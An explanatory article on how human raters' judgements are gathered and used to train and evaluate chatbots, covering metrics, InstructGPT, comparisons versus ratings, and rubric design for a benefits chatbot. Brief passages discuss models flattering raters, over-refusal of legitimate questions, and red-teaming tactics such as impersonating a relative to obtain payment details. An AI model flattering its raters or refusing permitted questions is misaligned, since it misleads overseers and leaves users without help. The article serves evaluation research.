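# Using human judgement to improve the helpfulness, correctness and safety of AI models

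## How human judgement is used to refine an AI model

Developers of chatbots and other AI models that write text rely on people to judge the quality of the models' answers, and use these judgements to change the models. Companies call these people raters, labellers, annotators or reviewers. Some are crowdworkers paid by the task; others are contractors, subject experts or users of the product. Raters judge one item at a time. An item consists of a request to the model (the prompt) and one or more answers to it.

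Human judgement is needed because basic training teaches a language model to predict the next word of text from the internet. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out that this is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. A program can check some of what users want, such as whether a sum is correct, but it is much harder to write one that checks whether a letter strikes the right tone or advice leaves out something important.

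### Helpfulness, correctness and safety

An answer is helpful if it gets the person closer to what they wanted, including anything they meant but did not type. A rater therefore has to infer the person's intention from the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their raters could get this wrong, since other people had written most of the prompts.

An answer is correct if its statements are true and it omits nothing that would change what the reader should do. Ouyang and colleagues began with the slightly different criteria of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Honesty means that a model's statements match its beliefs, but they had no way to check those beliefs, so they measured truthfulness instead, meaning whether the statements match the facts. For practical advice, even truthfulness is too narrow, because true statements can still mislead by what they leave out.

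An answer is safe if it does no physical, psychological or social harm to the user or anyone else. Raters struggle to judge this in the abstract. OpenAI at first asked its raters to mark answers as "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would later use the text. It replaced that question with three narrower ones: whether the answer would be inappropriate from a customer assistant, whether it denigrates a protected group, and whether it contains sexual or violent content.

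Helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness can conflict. When a user asks for something dangerous, the most helpful answer may be the most harmful. OpenAI prioritized helpfulness during training but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, and left a better rule for handling these conflicts to later work.

### Why counting shared words is not enough

A cheaper way to score text is to compare it with a reference answer and count the words they share. ROUGE, introduced in 2004 for summaries, is a family of such counts. The simplest is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. BLEU, a 2002 score for translations, instead calculates the share of the answer's word sequences that also occur in the reference, separately for sequences of one, two, three and four words. It then combines the four shares in a geometric mean and penalizes answers that are too short.

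Suppose a citizen asks when applications for a benefit close, and the reference answer is "You can apply until 31 March."

| Answer | True? | ROUGE (single words) | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| You can apply until 31 May. | No | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Applications close on 31 March. | Yes | 0.33 | 0 |

The false answer contains five of the reference's six words, while the true answer contains two. The true answer also shares no three-word sequence with the reference, which is enough to make its score zero on the basic form of BLEU. A citizen who trusted the higher-scoring answer could apply two months late.

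Real data show the same weakness. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Reading Between the Chapters*, built a set of 1,853 questions about 14 books, each with two reference answers from different AI models. A third model graded both sets of references at about 91 out of 100 on average. But the two references scored only 0.20 against each other on ROUGE-L, a variant based on the longest series of words two texts share in the same order. Answers from the system under test scored 0.16 against the references, although an AI judge (a language model that assesses answers) found that about one in six of them had the main point wrong. If two good answers score only 0.20, there is little room below that to separate good answers from bad ones. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) cites earlier research on summaries, which found that the variants of ROUGE disagree with one another more when people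 rate the summaries highly. This makes the score a poor guide for a developer whose model is already good.

Word overlap works for some tasks. In *CUS-QA* (2025), a test of questions about local knowledge, BLEU and ROUGE-L ranked whole systems much as human judges of correctness did, with correlations above 0.85, probably because many of the answers were names, which are easy to check by matching words. Most requests to a chatbot don't have such specific answers. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the customer prompts that Ouyang and colleagues sampled, while classification and question answering made up about 18%.

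### One answer, two verdicts

One problem with human judgement is that raters can disagree about the same answer. Spurthi Tallam, a software engineer, gave an example in the Hindustan Times in October 2026. A public-service chatbot correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but omits the application deadline. One rater passes the answer because the eligibility rules are accurate, while another fails it because a citizen who followed the advice would miss the deadline.

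Both raters have been careful, but they are judging different things, and nobody has told them which one counts. Tallam argues that before anyone calculates pass rates, someone in authority has to decide what the chatbot should help the citizen accomplish.

In measurement science, reliability is whether a measurement comes out the same when someone repeats it or another person makes it, and validity is whether it captures the quality it is meant to capture. Tallam points out that five people who share a misunderstanding will agree with remarkable consistency and still be wrong. Suppose the agency now instructs both raters to check only the eligibility rules. They agree perfectly that the answer passes, but citizens still miss the deadline, so the ratings have become more reliable without becoming more valid.

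Poor reliability is also a problem. If the verdict on an answer depends on which rater receives it, the pass rate depends as much on which raters the agency uses as on how well its chatbot answers.

### From judgements to a changed model

The work runs in a loop. The agency draws a sample of prompts, preferably real questions from citizens. The chatbot answers each one, perhaps several times so that raters can compare the answers. The raters pass or fail each answer, give it a score, or choose the better of two. The developers change the chatbot based on those judgements. Raters then judge the new version on prompts that the developers did not use to make the change, and the agency uses the remaining failures to help choose the next sample.

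Developers have several ways to make the change:

- They can continue the model's training on good answers that people wrote or selected (supervised fine-tuning).
- They can train a second model, a reward model, to predict what raters prefer, and then train the first to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.
- They can train the model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model (direct preference optimisation).
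- They can rewrite the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation.
- They can change the system around the model, such as the way it searches documents, and leave the model alone.

Sumit and colleagues did the last of these, and their results show why it is useful to judge again after every change. Their system answers questions about a book by first retrieving passages from it. For each version, an AI judge flagged answers whose main point contradicted the reference or concerned the wrong events, and the researchers analysed a dozen or so failures by hand. On 80 questions about the novel *Black Beauty*, the first redesign cut the share of flagged answers from 35% to 22%. The next redesign added a step that checked every passage against the question. The system then found 69% of the necessary chapters, up from 52%, but the share of flagged answers rose to 40% because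 the checking step often threw out correct passages that did not use the question's words. Judged by retrieval alone, this redesign would have looked like an improvement. Two more redesigns brought the share of flagged answers down to 21%, which is no real gain on 22%, since the judge's count varied by about two answers in 80 when it judged identical answers again.

### InstructGPT

Researchers first used human feedback to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games, and later to improve summaries. OpenAI then applied it to a wide range of instructions to produce InstructGPT, which appeared in 2022. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers to some prompts and ranked the model's answers to others. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model at the time, on the written answers, trained a reward model on the rankings, and then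 applied RLHF. They noted that they could repeat the last two steps indefinitely, collecting new comparisons of each improved model's answers.

The main result was that raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. Other raters, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

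However, the answers people prefer are not necessarily correct. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT models made things up about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%). But on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. Ouyang and colleagues also cautioned that the models had mostly learned the preferences of their contractors and of the researchers who instructed them, not "human values" in any broader sense.

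### Project Lily

A far more recent example is an OpenAI programme known internally as Project Lily, about which the news site 404 Media published leaked material in September 2026. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported that hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and judge possible replies. A contractor picks a task from a dashboard and sees a user's prompt, sometimes with the whole conversation, but no username. Above the prompt there is sometimes a "user memories summary", which describes what the person has used the chatbot for before and can include where they live.

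The rater reads the prompt and writes a summary of what the user seems to want, then critiques and rates a set of ChatGPT's answers. Writing the summary makes the rater decide what the request means before scoring any answers. If two raters score an answer differently, a supervisor can compare their summaries to see whether they understood the user differently. The scale runs from one to seven, according to International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily*.

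OpenAI's guide describes an excellent response as one that shows an understanding of the user's intent, is helpful and accurate, and reads as "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Much of the detail is about manner. Raters steer the model away from sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), emojis, patronising tones and "AI-speak", and mark down answers in which ChatGPT poses as a person. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, "I found some information" is acceptable but "as a chef, I like to..." is not.

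The pay is good, at more than $50 an hour according to one contractor, who also described the work as rote and said the guidelines changed constantly and often contradicted themselves. If this one person's account is right, the ratings may be less reliable, because a rating of six one month may not mean the same as a six the next.

Project Lily covers only part of what makes an answer good. Its raters flag obvious factual mistakes but do not otherwise check accuracy, so Tom's Hardware infers that at least one other team does. They escalate conversations that raise safety concerns, while OpenAI separately reviews users who may be planning to hurt others. A fluent, polite answer about a benefit scheme could plausibly score highly despite omitting the deadline, since only a rater who knew the scheme would notice the omission.

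Human review of chats also raises privacy concerns. Some of the users whose chats Cox saw had asked ChatGPT to keep the contents private. OpenAI told 404 Media that it first runs conversations through a model that removes personal details, but it acknowledges in its description of the model that uncommon identifiers can be missed. The setting that makes chats available for this use is on by default for Free, Plus and Pro accounts and off by default for business and educational ones. Switching it off does not withdraw earlier conversations. OpenAI did not answer before publication when asked where it had told users that people might read their chats, but it later pointed to a help page.

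In Europe that may not be enough. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, cites a September 2025 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. The court held that a company collecting people's data must inform them at the time of collection, whether or not the eventual reader could identify anyone. Applying the judgment to OpenAI is Constantin's own interpretation. For InstructGPT, by contrast, OpenAI used prompts from a test interface where customers repeatedly saw a notice that their data might be used for training.

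### What is left for people to judge

AI judges now do much of the routine scoring. In the *Black Beauty* work, they screened every answer, while people worked out why particular answers had failed, decided what the system should have done, and gave the final ratings (764 from ten annotators). In their survey of the field, *From Automation to Collaboration*, Samu, Seum and Islam (2026) consider people essential for annotation in specialist domains, for verifying adversarial test cases (inputs designed to make a model fail) and for validating the probes that auditors use to expose inconsistent behaviour. They also call this supervision costly and hard to scale.

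People also set the standard for judging answers. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) collected people's preferences on contested questions and the values behind them, and turned them into explicit criteria, or rubrics, that others can inspect. An AI judge can apply such criteria to many answers. The agency that runs a benefits chatbot must still decide whether it should always mention the deadline, and someone has to compare the AI judge's verdicts with human ones on real cases before relying on them.

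That comparison is of little use if the people hired to judge secretly have AI do it for them. In a follow-up, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) reported that several contractors had lost their jobs for doing this. According to the article, OpenAI's projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors, and the people who check their work are not allowed to use even Grammarly or AI translation.

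## Choosing the prompts and the form of judgement

Before raters start, a developer has to choose which prompts the model will answer and what form the judgements will take. Both choices limit what the developer can learn. If a benefits agency tests its chatbot only on easy questions, it will not learn how well the chatbot answers hard ones. If it asks raters only which of two answers is better, it will not find out whether either is good enough to give to a citizen.

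### Choosing prompts

Samples of real requests are the best test of everyday helpfulness, because they contain the topics, misspellings and half-explained situations that people bring to a chatbot. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a collection of human feedback from the chip company NVIDIA, drew prompts from WildChat, which has about a million, and ShareGPT, which contains conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share. The researchers filtered out prompts that might be unsafe and told raters to skip any that remained. This suited a study of helpfulness, but researchers can learn little about safety from the collection.

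Random samples can also miss rare cases. Suppose one question in 200 comes from someone who has recently moved from abroad and faces different rules. A random sample of 200 questions then has a 37% chance of including none from these people. The chatbot's log also does not include anyone who gave up on it and phoned the agency instead.

Deliberately hard prompts fill some of these gaps and mainly test correctness. The agency might write questions about parents who share custody or workers whose income changes every month. The answers show which cases the chatbot handles badly, but not how often citizens run into the problem, because the agency picked the questions for their difficulty.

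The difficulty of the prompts can also change the result of an experiment. When Wang and colleagues asked a general-purpose model to criticise and rewrite its own answers, its score rose from 57.6 to 64.6 on AlpacaEval, which has simple prompts such as how US states got their names. On Arena Hard, which has much harder prompts, the score barely changed, from 85.0 to 84.6. A developer who tested only on easy prompts would have thought the extra step worth adding everywhere.

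Developers test safety by having people try to get harmful answers out of the model, which is called red-teaming. A red-teamer might pose as a relative to get someone's payment details, or build up over several messages to asking how to hide income. Red-teamers find only the attacks they think of. A chatbot that refused every request would pass this test, so the agency also needs harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as which income a claimant does not have to declare.

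It is best to report results for ordinary and adversarial prompts separately. *HEART* (2026), a test of how well models give emotional support, contains 280 regular dialogues and 20 adversarial ones. If raters marked each answer in such a mix as a pass or a fail, a model could fail every adversarial dialogue and still pass 93% of the whole set. The adversarial set is also small, so a model that fails one adversarial dialogue in ten has a 12% chance of passing all 20.

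It is unsettled whether the person who writes the prompts in a live conversation should also rate the answers. Lambert raises the question in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a book on how developers train language models, because a model can win that person over with flattery. But the conversation has to continue in real time, so having someone else rate every answer is rarely practical. Lambert also advises collecting judgements on answers from the model the developer is training, or a closely related one, because different models write in different ways.

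### Ratings

In the simplest form of judgement, a rater scores one answer on its own. The score may be a yes or no, a number from 1 to 5, or a user's thumbs up or down. Each answer needs one judgement, and the score is absolute, so the agency can set a minimum standard and count how many answers reach it. A rubric is a more detailed version that splits the judgement into weighted criteria.

The main weakness of scoring answers on a scale is that raters use the scale differently. A strict rater might give answer A a 3 and answer B a 2, while a lenient rater would give them a 5 and a 4. Both prefer A, but if the strict rater sees only A and the lenient rater sees only B, B gets the higher score.

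Having several people rate each answer reduces this problem, and so does describing each point on the scale. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), an evaluation of healthcare chatbots, had raters choose only "yes", "somewhat" or "no" for each of four qualities, and gave examples of what each option meant. Another remedy is to show two answers together. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) instructed raters to score each answer from 1 to 5, and explained that they saw two side by side only to help them use the scale consistently.

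Ratings also tend to bunch at the top of the scale. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, found that people scored about 80% of one model's answers above 4 on a scale from 1 to 7. Such scores do little to separate good answers from very good ones. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025) recommends asking a question that divides answers at the level where most fall. If nearly all of the agency's answers are acceptable, its raters could instead judge whether each one could go to a citizen unchanged.

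### Comparisons and rankings

In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two answers to the same prompt and chooses the better one. The strict and lenient raters would now agree, since neither has to decide what deserves a 4. Comparing two answers is also much easier than writing an ideal one, which is one reason developers commonly train models on comparisons.

Comparisons can pick up differences that ratings miss. For an earlier NVIDIA collection, described in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), raters scored two answers from 1 to 5 and then compared them. When the two answers had the same helpfulness score, raters still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* concludes that developers can get a fine-grained order from significantly fewer comparisons than ratings.

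However, the number of possible comparisons grows quickly with the number of answers. Five answers need five ratings, but they form ten pairs. When Bansal and colleagues used the AI model GPT-3.5 as the judge, 24,600 ratings cost $150 and 46,500 comparisons cost $600, partly because it judged each pair in both orders. People cost far more, and Lambert puts a small contract for comparison data at around $500,000. A rater can instead rank all five answers at once, which supplies all ten comparisons but requires keeping five answers in mind.

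A comparison also doesn't record how good either answer is. If both answers omit the application deadline, the rater may choose the one with the friendlier tone, even though no citizen should receive either. Lambert notes that models can still learn from a comparison between two wrong answers, provided one is less wrong. But the result would mislead an agency deciding whether to launch a chatbot.

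Developers disagree about whether to allow ties. *HelpSteer2-Preference* gave raters six options, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". The researchers left out a middle option to stop raters from staying neutral and to make them look closely at small differences. A seventh option, "Neither response is valid", was for pairs so bad that picking a winner was pointless. The writing-style study instead told its raters to expect equal scores and not to force a winner.

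The *HelpSteer2-Preference* results suggest that forced choices do not get rid of ties. In 22% of the pairs, different raters' choices roughly cancelled out, and Wang and colleagues left those pairs out of training. A forced choice can therefore be useful when several people rate each pair, because near-ties show up as disagreement, but a single rater's forced choice between equal answers looks the same as a real preference. An option to reject both answers is useful in either case.

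The order of the answers can matter too. Raters in *HelpSteer2-Preference* preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. This could be because people favour what they read last, or because stronger models happened to supply more of the second answers. Randomising the order prevents an answer's position from favouring one model over another.

### Turning comparisons into scores

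A developer with thousands of comparisons usually wants one score per answer. The standard way to get it is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score, s, and that the difference between two scores determines how often one answer beats the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB)))

If the scores are equal, each answer wins half the time. As A's lead grows, its chance of winning approaches 100%.

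Suppose A beats B in 70% of comparisons and B beats C in 60%. Solving the formula for the differences gives:

- sA − sB = ln(0.70 / 0.30) = 0.847
- sB − sC = ln(0.60 / 0.40) = 0.405
- sA − sC = 0.847 + 0.405 = 1.253 (before rounding)

Putting 1.253 back into the formula gives a prediction that A beats C in 77.8% of comparisons, although no rater has compared the two. Developers can therefore rank many answers or models without testing every pair. *HEART*, for example, used the Bradley-Terry model to turn people's choices between pairs of replies into a single ranking of models and humans.

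Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, point out that comparisons reveal only differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score changes none of the predictions. A high score therefore means that an answer was preferred to the alternatives, which may all have been poor. The scores also have no natural range. One Bradley-Terry model in *HelpSteer2-Preference* gave scores between −33.5 and 2.7, whereas a reward model trained on ratings gave scores from about 0 to 4, where 4 meant perfectly helpful.

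The model fails when preferences form a cycle. Suppose A still beats B in 70% of comparisons and B still beats C in 60%, but when raters compare A with C, they prefer C in 60% of cases. No set of scores can fit this, since A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best the model can do is this:

| Result | Raters' choices | Bradley-Terry prediction |
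|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 70% | 57% |
| B beats C | 60% | 47% |
| C beats A | 60% | 47% |

The fitted scores put A first, C second and B third, so the model predicts the wrong winner in two of the three pairs. It also makes the answers look nearly equal, although raters had clear preferences. Developers cannot see either problem from the scores alone, so it is worth comparing the predictions with the actual results for each pair.

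Preferences can form a cycle when people focus on different qualities in different comparisons, according to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026). A rater might choose A over B because it is more complete, B over C because it is clearer, and C over A because it is shorter.

Cycles in the preferences can also arise when every rater is consistent. If one rater ranks the answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is the Condorcet paradox. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if every ranking is equally likely, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. Real raters agree more than that, but the paper proves a similar result for a model in which some answers are more popular than others. *Multiple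 latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies the same explanation to the choices of AI models, which can look incoherent overall because they mix several consistent orderings.

If the agency suspects that its raters want different things, it should have each of them rank three or more answers. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that two-way comparisons alone cannot reveal groups of raters with different preferences.

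### When people choose one answer and score another higher

It would be convenient if a rater who preferred A to B always gave A the higher score. Psychologists have known for decades that people are not so consistent. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered 173 students pairs of imaginary bets such as these:

- a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
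- a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

The bets are worth almost the same on average ($3.95 and $3.94). For each pair, the students chose which bet they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would sell each for. When students had chosen the safer bet, they put a higher price on the riskier one 83% of the time. The opposite reversal happened in only 6% of cases, so carelessness cannot explain the pattern.

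Lichtenstein and Slovic argued that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards, usually not far enough. People choosing between bets have no such starting point and pay more attention to the odds. The effect was weaker but still present when 14 students played the bets for real money. The two psychologists later found it among casino patrons in Las Vegas (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*).

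These reversals occurred when people chose between bets and then priced them. In the psychologists' earlier work, ratings of a bet's attractiveness had followed the odds, as choices did. The reversals therefore show that the form of a question can change people's preferences, but they don't show that ratings of a chatbot's answers will conflict with comparisons.

Bansal and colleagues tested that by collecting ratings and comparisons of the same AI answers and checking whether the higher-rated answer was also the one people chose. Across 500 comparisons by people, the two forms gave the same result only 41% of the time. Most of the mismatches were mild. In 45% of all comparisons, one form gave a tie and the other a winner, while in 14% the two forms gave opposite winners. Both forms gave the same winner in only 27%, so when both produced a winner, the winners differed about a third of the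 time.

Some of this is ordinary disagreement between people. When four people compared the same pairs, the fourth agreed with the verdict of the other three only 63% of the time, even when near misses counted as half an agreement. The form of the question also seems to have mattered. In one case, raters comparing two answers chose the denser one because the other was dull, while raters scoring the answers separately marked the denser one down for not following the instructions.

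*HelpSteer2-Preference* found much closer agreement. The difference between two answers' helpfulness scores correlated at 0.90 with how strongly raters preferred one to the other. But these raters had scored both answers just before comparing them, which probably encouraged them to be consistent, and the researchers had removed outlying judgements.

Developers are better off collecting both ratings and comparisons than converting one into the other. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues derived comparisons from ratings, but these trained poorer reward models than real comparisons did. Ratings and real comparisons each trained about equally good reward models on their own, and training on ratings first and then comparisons produced better ones. *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) also argues for combining the two, because most applications already have far more ratings than comparisons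 and it would be wasteful to discard the ratings.

The measured improvement also depends on the form of judgement used in testing. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers from the same chatbot. People judged these answers against those of an older OpenAI model. When they compared answers directly, the comparison-trained model's picks won 45% of the time, the ratings-trained model's picks 39%, and random picks 34%. When they scored the answers instead, both reward models improved on random picks by only 4 or 5 points, with the ratings-trained one slightly ahead. A developer who trains and tests with the same form may therefore overestimate the improvement.

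### Marking, criticising and rewriting

Ratings and comparisons do not show what is wrong with an answer. If the agency's raters give an answer 2 out of 5, the developers still have to work out whether the eligibility rule is wrong, the deadline is missing or the language is too technical. Other forms of judgement record more of this detail, but they take longer.

The quickest method is to have raters mark the faulty words. This shows developers where a mistake is, which is particularly useful in long answers, but not what the correct text would be. Raters may also disagree about where the faulty passage begins and ends. They cannot mark something that is missing, such as a deadline the answer should have included, so the form needs a separate box for omissions.

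Written criticism can cover omissions and explain why they matter. For *HelpSteer3*, raters wrote two to ten sentences about each answer, beginning with whether it was not, slightly, partially, mostly or perfectly helpful, which made it possible to compare the comments. Three to five people commented on each answer, and the researchers kept comments from the three whose overall verdicts were closest, because outliers in the early data tended to be mistaken. Comments averaged 438 characters overall and 519 for code, where raters could point to concrete faults.

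Criticism doesn't help if it is too vague to act on. A developer can act on "add the 31 March deadline" but not on "the tone is formal and the answer is mostly clear". Wang and colleagues used the human comments to train a model to write its own, and found that many of the model's comments described the answer without suggesting an improvement. To get about 16 useful comments on an answer, they had the model write 64. Raters should therefore name at least one specific change unless the answer needs none.

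Rewriting an answer is the fullest form of judgement because it produces a better one, but it takes the most work and suits only some answers. *HelpSteer3* left out answers that most raters called perfectly helpful, because there was nothing to fix, and those that most called not helpful, because an editor would have had to start again. It collected edits of about 14,500 answers and comments on about 81,600.

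Different people wrote the comments and made the edits, and at first many editors ignored the comments and changed whatever they disliked. These bad edits shortened answers by 122 characters on average, while good edits lengthened them by 33. The researchers suspected that editors were deleting text because that is easier than writing it. They had some of these answers edited again and required every editor to summarise the changes, which let them check whether the edit addressed the criticism.

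### Does richer feedback produce better models?

*HelpSteer3* offers some evidence that it does. Wang and colleagues built a system in which one model drafts an answer, another criticises it, and a third edits it in response. The last two were trained on the human comments and edits. The system raised the Arena Hard score from 62.4 to 74.8 when Llama 3.3 wrote the drafts, but only from 85.0 to 87.0 when a stronger NVIDIA model did.

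To find out whether the criticism itself helped, the researchers trained another editing model on the same edits without the criticism. On Arena Hard, the model trained with criticism scored 86.4 and the one trained without it scored 84.5. On the easier prompts of AlpacaEval, the model trained without criticism scored higher, 67.4 to 64.4. They concluded that criticism helps with difficult requests but not simple ones. This is plausible, but the Arena Hard gap is barely larger than the margin of error on each score, and an AI judge did the scoring.

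The system did best when it generated many drafts and comments for each prompt. The improvement doesn't seem to come only from having more chances to produce a good answer. The system scored 91.0 with criticism and editing, but the score was 88.5 when the researchers had the NVIDIA model write 16 drafts and a reward model pick the best, which required about the same amount of generated text.

They also had human raters compare the system's answers with the original model's on 50 prompts, of which 44 gave usable results. The system did better on 16, worse on 7 and about the same on 21. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 7 would happen by chance about 9% of the time, so this supports the other results but isn't conclusive.

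*Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback in Vision–Language Models* (Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues, 2026) describes a University of Florida experiment that compared four forms of feedback. The researchers asked 149 people to check descriptions of short video clips, and half of the descriptions contained errors. Each person used only one form of feedback: answering yes or no, selecting the wrong words, correcting the wrong words, or writing freely. They had 30 minutes to check up to 100 clips. The researchers excluded people whose feedback was poor and analysed the work of the remaining 136.

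Answering yes or no was fastest, followed by selecting words. Correcting words and writing freely took longest, with no clear difference between them. Free writing got the highest quality scores overall, though the scoring favoured it by giving extra credit for accurate added details, which a yes or no answer can't include. Its quality fell sharply as people tired, and in the last quarter of the task it scored below both selecting and correcting words. An agency that wants written criticism should therefore keep sessions short, or give raters a less demanding task after the first 20 minutes or so.

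Shahriari and colleagues then used the feedback to train two AI models to say whether a description matched its clip:

| Feedback | LLaVA-NeXT-Video accuracy | Video-LLaVA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% |
| Yes or no | 80% | 65% |
| Selecting wrong words | 80% | 57% |
| Correcting wrong words | 84% | 68% |
| Free writing | 90% | 75% |

Free writing gave the best results, but a plain yes or no achieved most of the gain for much less effort. Selecting words took longer than answering yes or no and was no more useful. The test used only ten clips, so small differences mean little. The prompts also included the person's feedback, so a model could get the right answer partly by reading what the person had written. The results may not apply to chatbots, whose answers are longer and can be wrong in more ways.

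The researchers also tried to save effort by having a language model turn the simpler feedback into full sentences. This raised Video-LLaVA's accuracy from 68% to 82% with corrections, but lowered it from 65% to 26% with yes-or-no answers, because the language model had to guess what was wrong, often incorrectly. The agency therefore has to ask raters why an answer failed if it needs to know.

### Matching the form to the purpose

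Most projects need more than one form of judgement. The benefits agency could have raters pass or fail a large sample of answers, write criticisms of those that fail, and rewrite only the failed answers that a short edit could fix.

| Purpose | Suitable form | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether answers are good enough to use | Yes or no, or a rating scale | Describe what each score means |
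| Decide which of two versions is better | Pairwise comparison | Let raters reject both answers |
| Find groups of raters who want different things | Ranking of three or more answers | Keep each person's ranking separate |
| Locate factual mistakes in long answers | Marking passages | Add a box for missing information |
| Find out why answers fail | Written criticism | Ask for a specific change and keep sessions short |
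| Show a model what a better answer looks like | Rewriting | Check that the edit fixes the stated problem |
| Test whether the chatbot resists misuse | Yes or no on adversarial conversations | Include harmless questions that look similar |

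## Writing guidelines and scoring rubrics

After deciding that raters will pass or fail each answer, the benefits agency still has to tell them what deserves a pass. The question "Is this answer helpful?" is so vague that two careful raters could disagree about an answer that omits a deadline. The agency needs a guideline that explains what raters should judge and how, across all prompts. It may also need a rubric for each prompt, listing what a good answer should contain and which mistakes it should avoid.

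### Turning a broad quality into questions

A good first step is to ask what a citizen should be able to do after reading the answer. Someone who asks about a housing benefit has to find out whether they qualify, and then send an application to the right place before the deadline. The agency can turn each of these needs into a question for its raters, such as "Does the answer state the deadline?" A rater can settle this by comparing the answer with the agency's rules. "Is the answer complete?" is harder, because raters must first decide what a complete answer contains.

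Each question should cover one thing. A rater asked whether an answer is "accurate and easy to read" has no right way to score one that is accurate but full of jargon. Questions also shouldn't overlap. If raters mark an answer down for a missing deadline under both "completeness" and "usefulness", the omission unintentionally counts twice.

Definitions take care of the obvious cases, but raters also need examples that lie close to the line. The guideline for the benefits chatbot might include these:

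| Question | Clear yes | Clear no | Borderline case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the answer state the deadline? | "Apply by 31 March." | "Apply soon." | "Apply by the end of March." Yes, because a citizen who follows this will apply in time. |
| Does it say where to apply? | It names the online form. | "Contact the authorities." | It gives only the phone number of the office that takes applications. Yes, because one call is enough. |
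| Does it invent a requirement? | "You must send a birth certificate" (the agency doesn't ask for one). | It lists only documents that the agency asks for. | "It may help to have your birth certificate ready." Yes, because some people will delay applying until they find it. |

The reasons in the last column help raters judge answers that the guideline doesn't mention. For example, a rater who knows why "the end of March" passes can work out that "before April" passes too.

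### Sparrow's 23 rules

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used this approach in 2022 for Sparrow, a chatbot that answered questions and looked up evidence for its answers. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes how the researchers split good behaviour in a conversation into 23 rules in ordinary language. For the rules, they drew on earlier research into the harms of language models and on conversations with experts. The rules included not making threats and not pretending to be human.

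Some rules also included exceptions. Sparrow was not allowed to give financial advice, including opinions on particular investments, but it could offer general information, such as that diversifying is usually wise. Without that exception, a strict rater might have marked any mention of money as a violation.

Raters judged each rule separately. In one task, people received a rule, tried to make Sparrow break it, and then recorded whether they had succeeded. After training, Sparrow broke the rules in 8% of these attempts.

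The specific rules also made raters more consistent. Their agreement, measured by a statistic called alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.53 on the specific rules and 0.37 on a general rule against harm. The comparison is useful because both kinds of judgement came from the same project. However, 0.53 is far from perfect agreement, so people can read even a specific rule differently.

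The general rule was still useful because it revealed harms that none of the specific rules covered. The benefits agency could likewise end its form with "Is anything else seriously wrong with this answer?" Raters will disagree more often about this question, so their responses are better used to write new rules than to calculate the score.

### When helpfulness and safety conflict

Suppose a citizen asks how to describe cash earnings so that they don't reduce the benefit. Explaining how to hide the money would answer the question but assist fraud, while a flat refusal would fail an honest claimant who only wanted to know which earnings count. If the guideline doesn't cover how to weigh these problems, each rater will decide alone.

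Telling raters that safety and accuracy always come first isn't enough. Under that rule, an answer that says only "please phone the agency" would beat every useful answer with a small flaw, because it contains nothing dangerous or false.

In the final evaluation of InstructGPT, OpenAI told raters to usually put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Raters could make an exception for an answer that was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as a loan application or medical or legal advice. A benefit claim is about as serious as a loan application, so under this rule the agency's raters would rarely use the exception.

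The agency could instead give its raters three steps:

1. Fail any answer that helps someone commit fraud or reveals another person's details, however good the rest of it is.
2. Fail any answer with a false statement or an omission that would cost the citizen money or time.
3. Judge the remaining answers on how much they help, and fail those that refuse a legitimate question.

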